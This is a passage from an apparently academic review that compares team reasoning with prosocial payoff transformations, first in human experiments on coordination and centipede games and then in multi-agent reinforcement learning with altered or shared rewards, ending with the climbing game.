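Van Lange (2008), in *Collective rationality*, argued that his model of social value orientation explains the results as well as team reasoning does. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, describe models of this type as assuming that players expect random choices but care about more than their own money. The models add a bonus to outcomes in which both players get the same amount and subtract the same sum from all other outcomes. A player who maximised the total payoff after this adjustment would choose C in all five games if the bonus was between £1 and £3.

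Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) replied in *Team reasoning and collective rationality* that payoff transformations fit the results only if players do not reason strategically. Players' stated expectations count against that assumption, because most people who chose C did not expect their partners to choose at random. But a prosocial player who expects her partner to choose C can choose it strategically too, though her concern for her partner does not explain why she expects this.

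Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, proposed that people project their own preferences onto others and so expect their partners to choose as they do. In Game 4, a selfish player who is sure that her partner will match her choice compares £8, £7 and £6, chooses C, and says that she expects her partner to choose C. To choose C in Game 5, she would have to be more than 75 per cent sure of a match if she thought the other two options equally likely. Colman and colleagues object that projection fails in simple games where the obvious solution requires the players to choose differently.

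### The same people, different stories

Before playing these games, the 81 participants chose one of five ways to allocate money to themselves and a partner in each of four short stories. They earned what they gave themselves plus what their partner gave them. In a story about raising funds for charity, option C gave £5 to oneself and £6 to the partner, while option D gave £6 and £4. Choosing C instead of D cost the participant £1 and gave the partner £2 more, whatever the partner did, as cooperating did in the first dilemma.

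Sugden points out that games of this kind cannot distinguish team reasoning from a prosocial orientation. In the charity story, for example, C is better than D for any individual whose weight on the partner's payoff exceeds 1/2. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for all four stories.

| Story | Cost of choosing C over D | Partner's gain | Weight must exceed | Chose C | Chose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
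| **Raising funds for charity** | £1 | £2 | 1/2 | 59% | 35% |
| **Campaigning against a GM crop site** | £2 | £3 | 2/3 | 49% | 36% |
| **Entering a prize draw** | £1 | £4 | 1/4 | 23% | 54% |
| **Playing poker online** | £1 | £3 | 1/3 | 22% | 59% |

A fixed weight on the partner's payoff does not explain these choices. People chose C least often in the prize draw and poker stories, where it gave the partner the most for each pound it cost the chooser. The players themselves received the money in every story, so the difference must come from the setting. The charity and campaign stories may have led people to think as "we", as Colman and colleagues intended, but they may equally have made people care more about their partners while still choosing as individuals.

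### Games that separate several kinds of reasoning

Colman, Pulford and Lawrence designed 12 games to compare team reasoning with Stackelberg reasoning and the first two levels of cognitive hierarchy theory. Sixty-eight people played them. In one game, a team reasoner chooses an option that could give her 2 and her partner 5, the highest total, while a Stackelberg reasoner chooses her part of an equilibrium that gives them 3 each. In the four games with four options, each kind of reasoning leads to a different choice. In the eight games with three options, two kinds of reasoning always lead to the same choice, so the researchers had to estimate how many people used each.

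| Choices consistent with | Three options (estimated) | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| **Level-1 reasoning** | 37% | 46% |
| **Stackelberg reasoning** | 31% | 18% |
| **Team reasoning** | 20% | 27% |
| **Level-2 reasoning** | 11% | 9% |

A second experiment with 59 people produced similar results. The researchers concluded that level-1, Stackelberg and team reasoning each explain part of the behaviour. However, the evidence for team reasoning is weak. Random choice among four options would put 25 per cent of choices in each row, close to the 27 per cent for team reasoning. The games also do not rule out benefactors, who would choose the team's option if they expected their partners to do the same.

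In the first experiment, 79 per cent of people also reported using more than one kind of reasoning in the same game, and the most common reason they gave for their choices was to avoid the worst payoff. In these games, a player who simply avoided options that might pay nothing would often make the same choice as a level-1 player, so some apparent level-1 reasoners may have been following this much simpler rule.

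Pulford and colleagues tested Stackelberg reasoning further in two experiments, with 72 and 127 people, using games with three options and symmetric payoffs. In the first experiment, people chose the Stackelberg option 65 per cent of the time when it led to an equilibrium and 59 per cent of the time when it did not, too close to show a reliable difference. In the second, the gap was wider, at 67 and 46 per cent.

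These symmetric games cannot separate Stackelberg reasoning from team reasoning. Both lead to the same choice in four of the six equilibrium games in the first experiment and five of the seven in the second. In the three games where the Stackelberg solution gave each player a payoff of only 1, between 21 and 39 per cent of players chose it. Pulford and colleagues suggest that team reasoning may have led players to aim for outcomes with a higher total payoff, but concern for the partner could have had the same effect.

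Participants in the second experiment also wrote down their reasons. One game was essentially Hi-Lo with three options, and 94 per cent chose the best one. Of these, 36 per cent said they wanted the highest joint payoff, 21 per cent referred to what their partner would probably choose, and 13 per cent mentioned equality. Benefactors and team reasoners both want the highest joint payoff, so even these explanations do not show which kind of reasoning people used.

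### Knowing that the partner belongs to the same group

In *Group membership, team preferences, and expectations*, Guala, Mittone and Ploner (2013) varied what players knew about each other's group membership in a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two actions. They tried three ways of creating groups, one of which failed to make people identify with their group. Belonging to the same group consistently increased cooperation only when membership was common knowledge. When one player knew more than the other, the effect was unsystematic.

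If sharing a group only led people to put more weight on a fellow member's payoff, a player would only need to know that the partner belonged to the group. Whether the partner knew that they shared a group would matter only if it changed what the player expected the partner to do. The need for common knowledge fits Gold and Sugden's schema, in which members know that they all identify with the group, but it also fits individuals who cooperate only when they expect cooperation, because a partner who does not know that they share a group has less reason to cooperate.

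### A shared goal in the centipede game

In a centipede game, two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of the money, which ends the game, or passes. *Team reasoning—Experimental evidence on cooperation from centipede games* (Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues, 2018) used a version in which the first player can start by taking €8 and leaving €2 for the other. Each pass doubles the money and gives the other player the same choice. After four passes, the first player gets €128 and the second gets €32.

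At the last decision, a selfish second player would take €64 rather than pass and get €32. Anticipating this, a selfish first player would take the money one step earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first decision, where she takes €8. Yet in experiments most people pass at the start. A prosocial player has a reason to pass even if her partner takes the money straight afterwards, because passing then halves her own payoff but multiplies her partner's by eight. If she values her partner's payoff more than 2/7 as much as her own, passing is worthwhile at every decision, whatever her partner does next.

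To test whether a shared goal encourages team reasoning, the researchers assigned 323 students to one of three versions of the game, in which each player could pass at most twice. The first was the standard game. In the second, the players could win a joint prize of €200, with €160 going to the player who ended the game and €40 to the other. Their chance of winning started at 5 per cent and doubled with each pass, up to 80 per cent, so the expected payoffs were the same as in the standard game. The third version had the same prizes and probabilities as the second but described the players as footballers passing a ball before one of them shot at goal.

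| Version | People | Average passes by first player | Average passes by second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 111 | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| **Joint prize** | 121 | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| **Football** | 91 | 1.95 | 1.81 |

The researchers attribute the increases to team reasoning. Fixed weights on the expected payoffs do not explain them, because those payoffs are the same in all three versions. But attitudes to risk could explain part of the difference between the standard and joint-prize versions. Suppose a selfish person's utility is the square root of the money she receives. In the standard game, she loses utility if she passes and her partner then takes the money. In the joint-prize version, passing doubles her chance of winning but replaces a €160 prize with a €40 one, which has half the utility, so her expected utility stays the same.

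The football and joint-prize versions have identical prizes and probabilities, so comparing them avoids this problem. The students also stated whether they expected their partners to pass. They expected passing more in the football version, but they still passed more often than in the standard game after the researchers adjusted for expectations. Cooperation was also high when the researchers repeated the football version with fans watching World Cup matches in Bavarian beer gardens.

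The football description could still have changed players' payoffs rather than the agent they reasoned for. Passing to a teammate is normal in football, and players may have cared more about a teammate than about an anonymous partner. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the description from the effect of the money, but it does not distinguish a change in agency from a change in social preferences.

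Other researchers have studied these preferences directly. *Reasons for Cooperating in Repeated Interactions* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2016) compares six explanations of cooperation, including social value orientation and reciprocity, in two centipede experiments. *Social Value Induction and Cooperation in the Centipede Game* (Pulford, Krockow and colleagues, 2016) reports two other experiments, which induced particular orientations to see how they affected people's choices over 20 rounds. Participants changed partners anonymously after every round, which limited how far they could build a reputation with one partner. Assigning orientations at random gives better evidence of their causal effect than measuring them does, but anyone who passes could still be either a prosocial individual or a team reasoner.

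### Measuring orientation and beliefs

A better test would need to establish what a prosocial individual would do before counting a different choice as team reasoning. This requires information about both her preferences and her beliefs. Pletzer and colleagues describe the older goal-expectation hypothesis, that people cooperate only if they want mutual cooperation and expect it from others. In *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games*, Ackermann and Murphy (2019) measured social preferences and beliefs together and explained more than half of the variation in individuals' contributions to a shared fund, far more than orientation usually explains alone.

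In one repeated game, people's social preferences changed somewhat in response to what others did. Researchers should therefore measure these preferences before the game, ideally on an earlier day, so that the game does not influence participants' answers. The measure also needs to distinguish moderate weights on others' payoffs from high ones, which the six main items of the slider measure do not do.

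Experiments should record participants' beliefs as probabilities instead of single guesses. In Game 3 of the 2008 experiment, 45 people chose C, and 11 of them did not expect their partner to choose it. A benefactor who expected the partner to choose D would still choose C, but one who was sure the partner would choose E would choose E. So someone who was sure of E and chose C would not be acting as a benefactor, although she might be making a mistake. But if she guessed E only because she thought it somewhat more likely than C, choosing C could still be a benefactor's best reply.

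### Varying omega

Butler (2012), in *A choice for 'me' or for 'us'?*, used Bacharach's circumspect team reasoning to derive how low the ratio of costs to benefits must be for team reasoners to cooperate. He combined this threshold with assumptions about players' types and beliefs to predict how cooperation would vary across games, and reported strong support from two experiments. But prosocial individuals also cooperate more readily as this ratio falls, so the results could reflect prosocial preferences instead of team reasoning. Experimenters could avoid this problem by varying omega, the probability that each player reasons as a member of the team, while keeping the payoffs the same.

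Suppose people play the second dilemma, in which cooperating alone lowers the pair's average payoff. After both have chosen, a computer carries out each choice with a known probability and otherwise replaces it with defection. If everyone reasons as a team, this probability acts as omega. Each player must allow for the computer replacing her own choice as well as her partner's, so team reasoners who maximise the average payoff should cooperate only when the probability exceeds 2/3.

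If the probability began at 1 and fell over successive rounds, benefactors who expected one another to keep cooperating would have no reason to stop until it reached 1/3. If it began at 0 and rose, benefactors who expected one another to keep defecting would never have a reason to start cooperating. Team reasoners should switch at 2/3 whether the probability was rising or falling. Changing partners after every round would reduce the incentive to build a reputation.

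Orientation would affect the results when the probability was falling. An individual who gave her partner's payoff a weight of 1/2 would stop cooperating at 2/3, even if she expected her partner to keep cooperating, so she would look like a team reasoner. The rising sequence would distinguish her from a team reasoner, because she would keep defecting above 2/3 if she expected her partner to keep defecting. Some participants would doubt that their partners reasoned as a team. The true omega would then be lower than the announced probability, and team reasoners would cooperate only at a higher announced probability.

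## Reinforcement learning with altered individual rewards

Designers who want learning agents to cooperate often use a payoff transformation. A formula combines each agent's reward from the environment (its given payoff) with the other agents' rewards, and the agent trains on the result (its effective payoff) instead of the original reward. In most of this work the agents are independent learners, which means each adjusts only its own policy and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

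Li and colleagues trace the use of social value orientation in this field to *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017). In that paper, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer gave each agent a fixed weighted sum of its own reward and the others'. Some software is now designed to separate given payoffs from effective ones. In Pant and Yu's *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of twenty test games, each game's payoffs stay fixed while the user switches the agents' rewards between private, integrated and cooperative modes.

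### From the effective matrix to a reward function

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, based their reward function on Kelley and Thibaut's interdependence theory. They describe any distribution of rewards by an angle, whose tangent is the average reward of the other agents divided by the agent's own. The angle is 45 degrees if the rewards are equal and 90 degrees if only the others get anything. Each agent has a target angle, its orientation, and pays a penalty for missing it:

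effective reward = own reward − *c* × |target angle − actual angle|

The number *c* sets the strength of the penalty. In the first dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. For an agent with a target of 45 degrees, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both match the target, while the two unequal outcomes miss it by 45 degrees, or about 0.79 radians.

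*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) replaces the penalty with the weighted formula from psychology, in which the effective reward is cos *θ* times the agent's own reward plus sin *θ* times the average of the other agents' rewards. The paper presents this as a new implementation of the same idea, but the two versions can lead to different choices. The table gives player 1's effective payoffs in the first dilemma, with inequity aversion for comparison.

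| First dilemma | Target of 45°, *c* = 2 | Inequity aversion, *α* = *β* = 1/2 | Weighted formula, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| **Only player 1 cooperates** | −1.57 | −1.5 | 2.12 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 1.43 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

With the penalty, a "prosocial" agent is nearly identical to an inequity-averse one and does best by matching its partner, but under the weighted formula its dominant strategy is to cooperate.

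McKee, Bai and Fiske trained agents with the weighted formula to play Coins, a game in which two players of different colours move around a room collecting coins. A player gains 1 for each coin collected, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking a coin of the other player's colour is therefore worth cos *θ* − 2 sin *θ*, which is negative above about 27 degrees, the same threshold as in the first dilemma. Agents at 0 degrees learned to take coins of both colours, and their combined score stayed around zero. Agents at 45 degrees learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they left their partner's coins alone and their combined score rose markedly.

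### Inequity aversion over time

Players in a matrix game receive their payoffs at the same moment, but in a longer game one agent may collect a reward a few steps before another, so comparing rewards step by step would exaggerate the inequality between them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) solved this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* by applying Fehr and Schmidt's formula at every step to running totals of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less.

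They tested it on groups of five agents in two games that have since become standard. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. Agents in either game can also fine one another at a distance. Selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes for the group in both games.

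In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead helped a great deal, but aversion to being behind did not. In Harvest, aversion to being behind helped much more than aversion to being ahead, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others when they overharvested. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning. A learning agent struggles to connect eating an apple now with a bare orchard hundreds of steps later, but the penalty for inequality arrives almost immediately. The altered reward therefore makes a cooperative policy easier to learn as well as more valuable to the agent.

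### Uniform and mixed orientations

McKee, Gemp and colleagues used their target angles in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. A patch dies when an agent eats its last apple. They trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played together at a time. In uniform populations every agent had the same target, and in mixed ones the targets varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward per group and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents get the same reward and 0 if one agent gets everything.

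| Population | HarvestPatch, reward | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, reward | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **All 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **All 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Mixed, average 45°** | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| **Mixed, average 60°** | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| **Mixed, average 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

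The uniform altruists earned a lot of reward but shared it very unevenly. Each agent's goal was for the others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them. Most agents settled into the unrewarded work, and a few specialised in eating. Kelley and Thibaut had foreseen this problem, noting that in many games, if one person tries to maximise the other's payoff, the other does better by pursuing her own given payoff than by returning the favour. A payoff transformation that removes a conflict of interest can therefore create a new coordination problem.

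The researchers conclude that diversity helps. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. However, the researchers trained no uniform populations at 60 or 75 degrees, the averages at which mixed populations did best. Both kinds of population exist only at an average of 45 degrees, where the difference was small in HarvestPatch and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a high average that stops short of pure altruism. The mixed HarvestPatch populations with high averages provide better evidence for diversity, because a wider spread of targets among them went with a slightly higher median. There was no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup.

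In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets also spared the last apple in a patch more often than others in the same population and kept farther away from other agents, which protected the patches from crowding. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and left for the river while they could still see apples to eat.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined altruism and fairness in one formula. For two agents with positive returns it is:

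effective return = (*a* × own return^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × other's return^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The formula uses total future rewards instead of the reward at a single step. If *ρ* is 1, it is an ordinary weighted sum. As *ρ* falls, the agent with the lower return counts for more. In Cleanup, the researchers set *a* to 0.3 and *ρ* to 0.2. With these values, returns of 1 each are worth 1, returns of 3 for the agent and 0 for its partner are worth less than 0.01, and returns of 0 for the agent and 3 for its partner are worth about 0.5. In the first dilemma, this agent would therefore cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector.

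Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning action failed half the time. Both agents cleaned the river in nine of the ten runs with the combined formula, and in two with inequity aversion. When the agents were selfish, or when each received the pair's average reward, one cleaned and the other free-rode in every run. Pairs earned 0.31 per step with the combined formula, 0.18 with the average reward, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 when selfish. When cleaning always worked, the two agents shared the job in only six of ten runs. The combined formula also produced the highest reward in Harvest, 0.72 per step against 0.58 for the next best method, but that comparison used only one random seed.

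### Learning whom to share with

The designer chose each agent's orientation in these experiments, but in *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) the agents learn it. They minimise losses, which are negative rewards. Each agent starts with only its own loss and can pass part of it to the others without changing the total loss. One agent might end up with 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of a second agent's and 0.5 of a third's.

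The aim is to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. This ratio is infeasible to compute for a large game, so each agent uses a local estimate. In effect, an agent keeps its current mixture while its loss is falling and changes it otherwise. The method improved results for the group and for each agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, several larger games, and a road network where selfish route choices slow everyone down.

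Li and colleagues combined learned sharing with a division of labour. Each agent learns what share of its reward to give to every other agent, and training adjusts these shares to increase that agent's own given reward. The shares an agent receives describe its role, and its policy takes this description as an input. Li and colleagues also limited how many distinct roles can emerge.

One of their tests was an escape room with three agents. An agent that leaves through the door gets a reward of 10, but only if the other two pull a lever, and each move reduces an agent's reward by 1. The agents settled into stable roles, one at the door and two at the lever, in about a quarter of the training that D3C needed. The agents at the lever gave rewards to the one at the door, even though that agent already received the 10 for leaving. Li and colleagues suggest that this fixed the role of door-opener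 early, after which the other roles followed. The agents almost stopped sharing rewards once their roles were stable.

In a ten-agent version of Cleanup, agents trained with this method earned about twice as much reward as agents that learn to give each other incentives. The method worked best with two permitted roles, which matches the two jobs in the game, and nearly as well with three or four. With one role, all the agents behaved alike, and with nine, some did no useful work.

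### The same formulas in Hi-Lo

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents have an incentive to act against the group's interest, and altered rewards can reduce it. Hi-Lo has no such incentive. The next table applies each formula with a fixed orientation to Hi-Lo's payoffs of 2, 1 and 0.

| Effective reward in Hi-Lo | Both High | Both Low | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target angle of 45°** | 2 | 1 | Depends on the angle assigned |
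| **Weighted formula, 45°** | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0 |
| **Inequity aversion** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Altruism and fairness combined** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As in models of people, the weighted formula only rescales the payoffs and inequity aversion leaves them unchanged. Comparing running totals makes no difference, because the two agents' totals stay equal. The combined formula also changes nothing, because when both agents receive the same amount, it gives that amount. In all three cases, both agents choosing Low is still an equilibrium.

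In the target-angle formula, both High and both Low have an angle of 45 degrees, so whatever the target, the penalty is the same at the two equilibria and cannot favour one over the other. A mismatch gives each agent a reward of 0, which leaves the angle undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. McKee, Gemp and colleagues give no rule for this case. The natural choice is 45 degrees, since the rewards are equal. The penalty is then the same in every cell and has no effect on the game.

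Many programming languages instead have a function that returns an angle of 0 for two zeros. An agent with a target of 0 degrees would then be penalized for matching but not for mismatching. If the penalty were between 1 and 2, the agent would prefer nothing for both players to 1 each, but would still prefer 2 each to nothing, so High would be dominant. This is the same odd preference that selects High in one version of Hi-Lo and fails in another, but here it would result only from a programming convention. The penalty is in that range only if *c* is between about 1.3 and 2.5, with angles in radians. The researchers used 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, which are too small to remove the Low equilibrium under any convention.

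Learned sharing does not solve the problem either. Suppose each agent's loss in Hi-Lo is 3 minus its payoff. The worst equilibrium is the mixed one, with a total loss of 14/3, and the lowest possible total is 2, so the price of anarchy is 7/3. Sharing only multiplies each agent's loss by some number. As long as that number is positive, the equilibria and the price of anarchy stay the same. Gemp and colleagues state that giving every agent the group's average loss reduces the price of anarchy to its minimum of 1 if that loss has a single local minimum. In Hi-Lo, the average loss has two local minima, one at each pure equilibrium.

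Independent learners will often reach High anyway. If both choose High with probability *p*, the expected reward for High is 3*p* − 1 more than for Low. Training therefore pushes them towards High when *p* is above one third, as it is when they start by choosing at random, and towards Low when it is below. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number may change how fast the learners move, but not the direction.

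Orientation makes more difference in the Stag Hunt, because a lone stag hunter and her partner receive different payoffs. In Aumann's version, while its partner still acts at random, a selfish agent earns more on average by hunting hare. An agent that maximises the sum of the two payoffs averages 13 by hunting stag and 11 by hunting hare, so its early training favours stag. This fits Peysakhovich and Lerer's result, which Wei and colleagues summarise as a higher probability of converging to the good equilibrium.

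In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with different orientations in several games. One was a Stag Hunt that pays each agent 4 if both hunt stag, 2 for hunting hare whatever the partner does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Agents chose between stag and hare by collecting two kinds of token before they met. Under the weighted formula, stag is the better choice when the probability that the partner hunts stag exceeds the following values.

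| Orientation | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| **−15°** | 68% |
| **0°** | 50% |
| **60°** | 18% |
| **75°** | 11% |

In the experiment, a population of selfish agents learned to hunt hare. In the mixed population, agents with higher angles collected a larger share of stag tokens. Yet at every angle in the table, it is still an equilibrium for both agents to hunt hare. Orientation made hunting stag less risky, which changed the equilibrium the agents were likely to reach.

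### Shaping that keeps the equilibria

Designers sometimes add rewards to guide learning without changing the goal. In potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, the designer assigns every state of the game a number, its potential, and adds a bonus at each step:

bonus = *γ* × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

Here *γ* is the discount factor, the weight training gives to a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Over a whole game the bonuses cancel, because the agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses that potential when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of 0, only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can affect that.

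According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2011 that this kind of shaping does not change the set of Nash equilibria in a game with several agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that for any bonus of another form, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the shaping also preserves the equilibria if the potential changes during training.

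Suppose two agents each walk into a High room or a Low room and then receive the Hi-Lo payoffs. The designer gives each agent a potential of 1 while it is in the High room, and *γ* is 1. An agent gains 1 on entering that room and loses 1 when the game ends. Both choosing Low is still an equilibrium, but the early bonus may lead inexperienced agents to try the High room more often and so settle there. A potential favouring the Low room could have the opposite effect. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that potential-based shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the potential.

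If the designer instead added a reward of 1.5 for entering the High room and never took it back, High would be worth 3.5 or 1.5 and Low 0 or 1. High would then be dominant, and the Low equilibrium would disappear. This bonus changes the agents' objectives. It works because the designer already knew that the agents should choose High and built that into the rewards, as in the repaired version of Colman's transformation.

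### The individual still optimises

The training rule for these agents is known, whereas experimenters have to infer from a person's choices and reports whether that person reasons as an individual or as a member of a team. The rule adjusts one agent's policy to increase that agent's own effective reward, given how the others currently behave. McKee, Bai and Fiske describe social value orientation as redefining "self-interest to incorporate the interests of a broader group", which is a payoff transformation. No step in the training compares combinations of actions and assigns each agent its part in the best one, so there is no agency transformation.

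Madhushani and colleagues trained an additional, selfish agent with the mixed population as its partners. In the Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate mostly with partners that cooperated and to defect against those that defected, which is the best reply to each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to defect against all of them, because their willingness to cooperate did not depend on what it did.

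Li and colleagues' method comes closest to planning for a group, because its limit on roles applies to all the agents together. But the designers set that limit from their knowledge of the task, and it does not determine which agent takes which role. The agents work that out through sharing, and each agent shares to increase its own given reward.

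## Reinforcement learning with one shared reward

Designers can also give all the agents the same reward. This payoff transformation removes every conflict of interest, so the agents agree on which outcomes are better, as the players in Hi-Lo do. They still have to coordinate their actions.

### The common-payoff problem

Researchers usually model a group with one shared reward as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

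- a set of agents, each with its own actions
- a set of states that the environment can be in, with a probability for each starting state
- probabilities for the next state, which depend on the current state and on everyone's actions
- private observations for each agent, which may reveal only part of the state
- a single reward that goes to every agent and depends on the state and everyone's actions
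- a discount factor for later rewards.

Each agent follows a policy for choosing actions based on its own past observations and actions. A joint policy specifies what every agent does, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. Hi-Lo is a Dec-POMDP with one state, one step and nothing to observe.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with private observations. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers receives a private signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time, and then enters a door. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the other door. If they split up, they lose 2 in one version and 20 in another.

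| Joint policy | Splitting up costs 2 | Splitting up costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both follow their own signals** | 5.36 | −0.4 |
| **Both always enter the left door** | 0 | 0 |

A planner who saw both signals could average 6 in either version. Without communication, the rescuers should use their signals when the penalty for splitting up is small and ignore them when it is large, although the signals are equally accurate in both cases.

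### Best joint policies and equilibria

Garrido-Merchán proves that the best joint policy in a common-payoff problem is always a Nash equilibrium. All the agents receive the same reward, so if one agent could increase its own reward by changing only its own policy, the change would increase everyone's reward, and the original joint policy would not have been the best.

But an equilibrium need not be the best joint policy. Suppose two agents share a reward of *K* if both choose action 1, 0 if both choose action 0, and −*P* if they differ, where *K* and *P* are positive. Both choosing action 0 is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would reduce the reward from 0 to −*P*. The best joint policy earns *K*, and since *K* can be any size, there is no limit to how far an equilibrium can fall below it.

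The rescuers can also be stuck in a worse equilibrium. In the version where the penalty for splitting up is 20, suppose one rescuer always follows her signal. If the other rescuer's signal is "left", he can expect −0.4 from the left door and −13.6 from the right, so he should follow his signal too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to follow their signals, even though they would do better if they both always chose the left door.

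Bacharach proved the same relationship between a team's best plan and the equilibria of team benefactors.

### Two gradient learners in Hi-Lo

A gradient learner repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that increases its expected reward. Suppose agent 1 chooses High with probability *p* and agent 2 chooses it with probability *q*. Their expected shared reward in Hi-Lo is:

expected reward = 2*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

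As agent 1 raises *p*, the reward changes at a rate of 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1, which is positive only when *q* is above the usual threshold of one third. For agent 2 the rate is 3*p* − 1. In the table, both agents start with the same probability, and each update adds one tenth of this rate to it.

| Updates | Probability of High, starting at 0.5 | Probability of High, starting at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
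| **0** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **1** | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| **2** | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| **3** | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| **4** | 0.81 | 0 |
| **5** | 0.95 | 0 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 |

Both pairs have the same reward function and learning rule, but the second pair ends up with half the reward of the first. Once both agents always choose Low, neither can increase the reward by changing only its own probability of choosing High. If the agents start with different probabilities of choosing High and take small steps, they both learn to choose High when those starting probabilities add up to more than 2/3. With starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this would happen in seven runs out of nine.

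Learning agents usually start by choosing more or less at random, which is enough for them to succeed in Hi-Lo and in any other symmetric common-payoff game with two actions and two equilibria of the same kind. Suppose the payoff is *a* at the better equilibrium, *b* at the worse one, and *c* for a mismatch, with *a* > *b* > *c*. An agent that deviates alone loses *a* − *c* at the better equilibrium and only *b* − *c* at the worse one, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. An agent whose partner chooses at random averages (*a* + *c*)/2 from the better equilibrium's action and (*b* + *c*)/2 from the other, so it moves towards the better equilibrium.

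Payoff dominance and risk dominance also agree in the game with payoffs of *K*, 0 and −*P*, although Garrido-Merchán describes them as conflicting there. A player who deviates alone loses *K* + *P* at the better equilibrium and *P* at the worse one.

A shared reward can also remove a conflict between the two criteria. If both hunters in Aumann's Stag Hunt receive the average of their payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice when the partner's probability of hunting stag is above 3/8, down from 7/8. Averaging also makes cooperation dominant in the first dilemma and turns the second into a game like Hi-Lo. Gradient learners that start at even odds would therefore reach the team's best outcome in all these games without comparing combinations of actions.

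### The climbing game

With three actions, the best outcome can be much harder to learn. Claus and Boutilier introduced two such games in 1998. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) uses both to test learning methods. One agent chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and both receive the number in the cell. The first is the climbing game.

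| Climbing game | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best combination is row 3 and column 1, worth 11. Row 2 and column 2, worth 7, is also an equilibrium. A team reasoner who knows the payoffs identifies the best combination and does her part in it.

Suppose instead that both agents start by choosing at random. The row agent averages 3.67 from row 1, −7.67 from row 2 and −6.33 from row 3. The column agent averages −6.33 from column 1, −5.67 from column 2 and 1.67 from column 3. They therefore begin to favour row 1 and column 3, which together pay 5. Once the row agent mostly chooses row 1, the column agent does better with column 2, which pays 6. The row agent's best reply to column 2 is row 2, which pays 7, and the agents settle on that pair.

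Both agents would have to change together to move from this equilibrium to the better one. If only one changes, they get −30. Even before they reach this equilibrium, row 3 is the row agent's best choice only if its partner chooses column 1 at least about 65 per cent of the time, assuming the partner divides its other choices evenly.

This is an example of relative overgeneralisation, in which agents settle on a worse joint outcome because its actions do better on average against partners who are still exploring. Row 3 is part of the best plan, but it looks bad to an agent whose partner has not yet learned to choose column 1.

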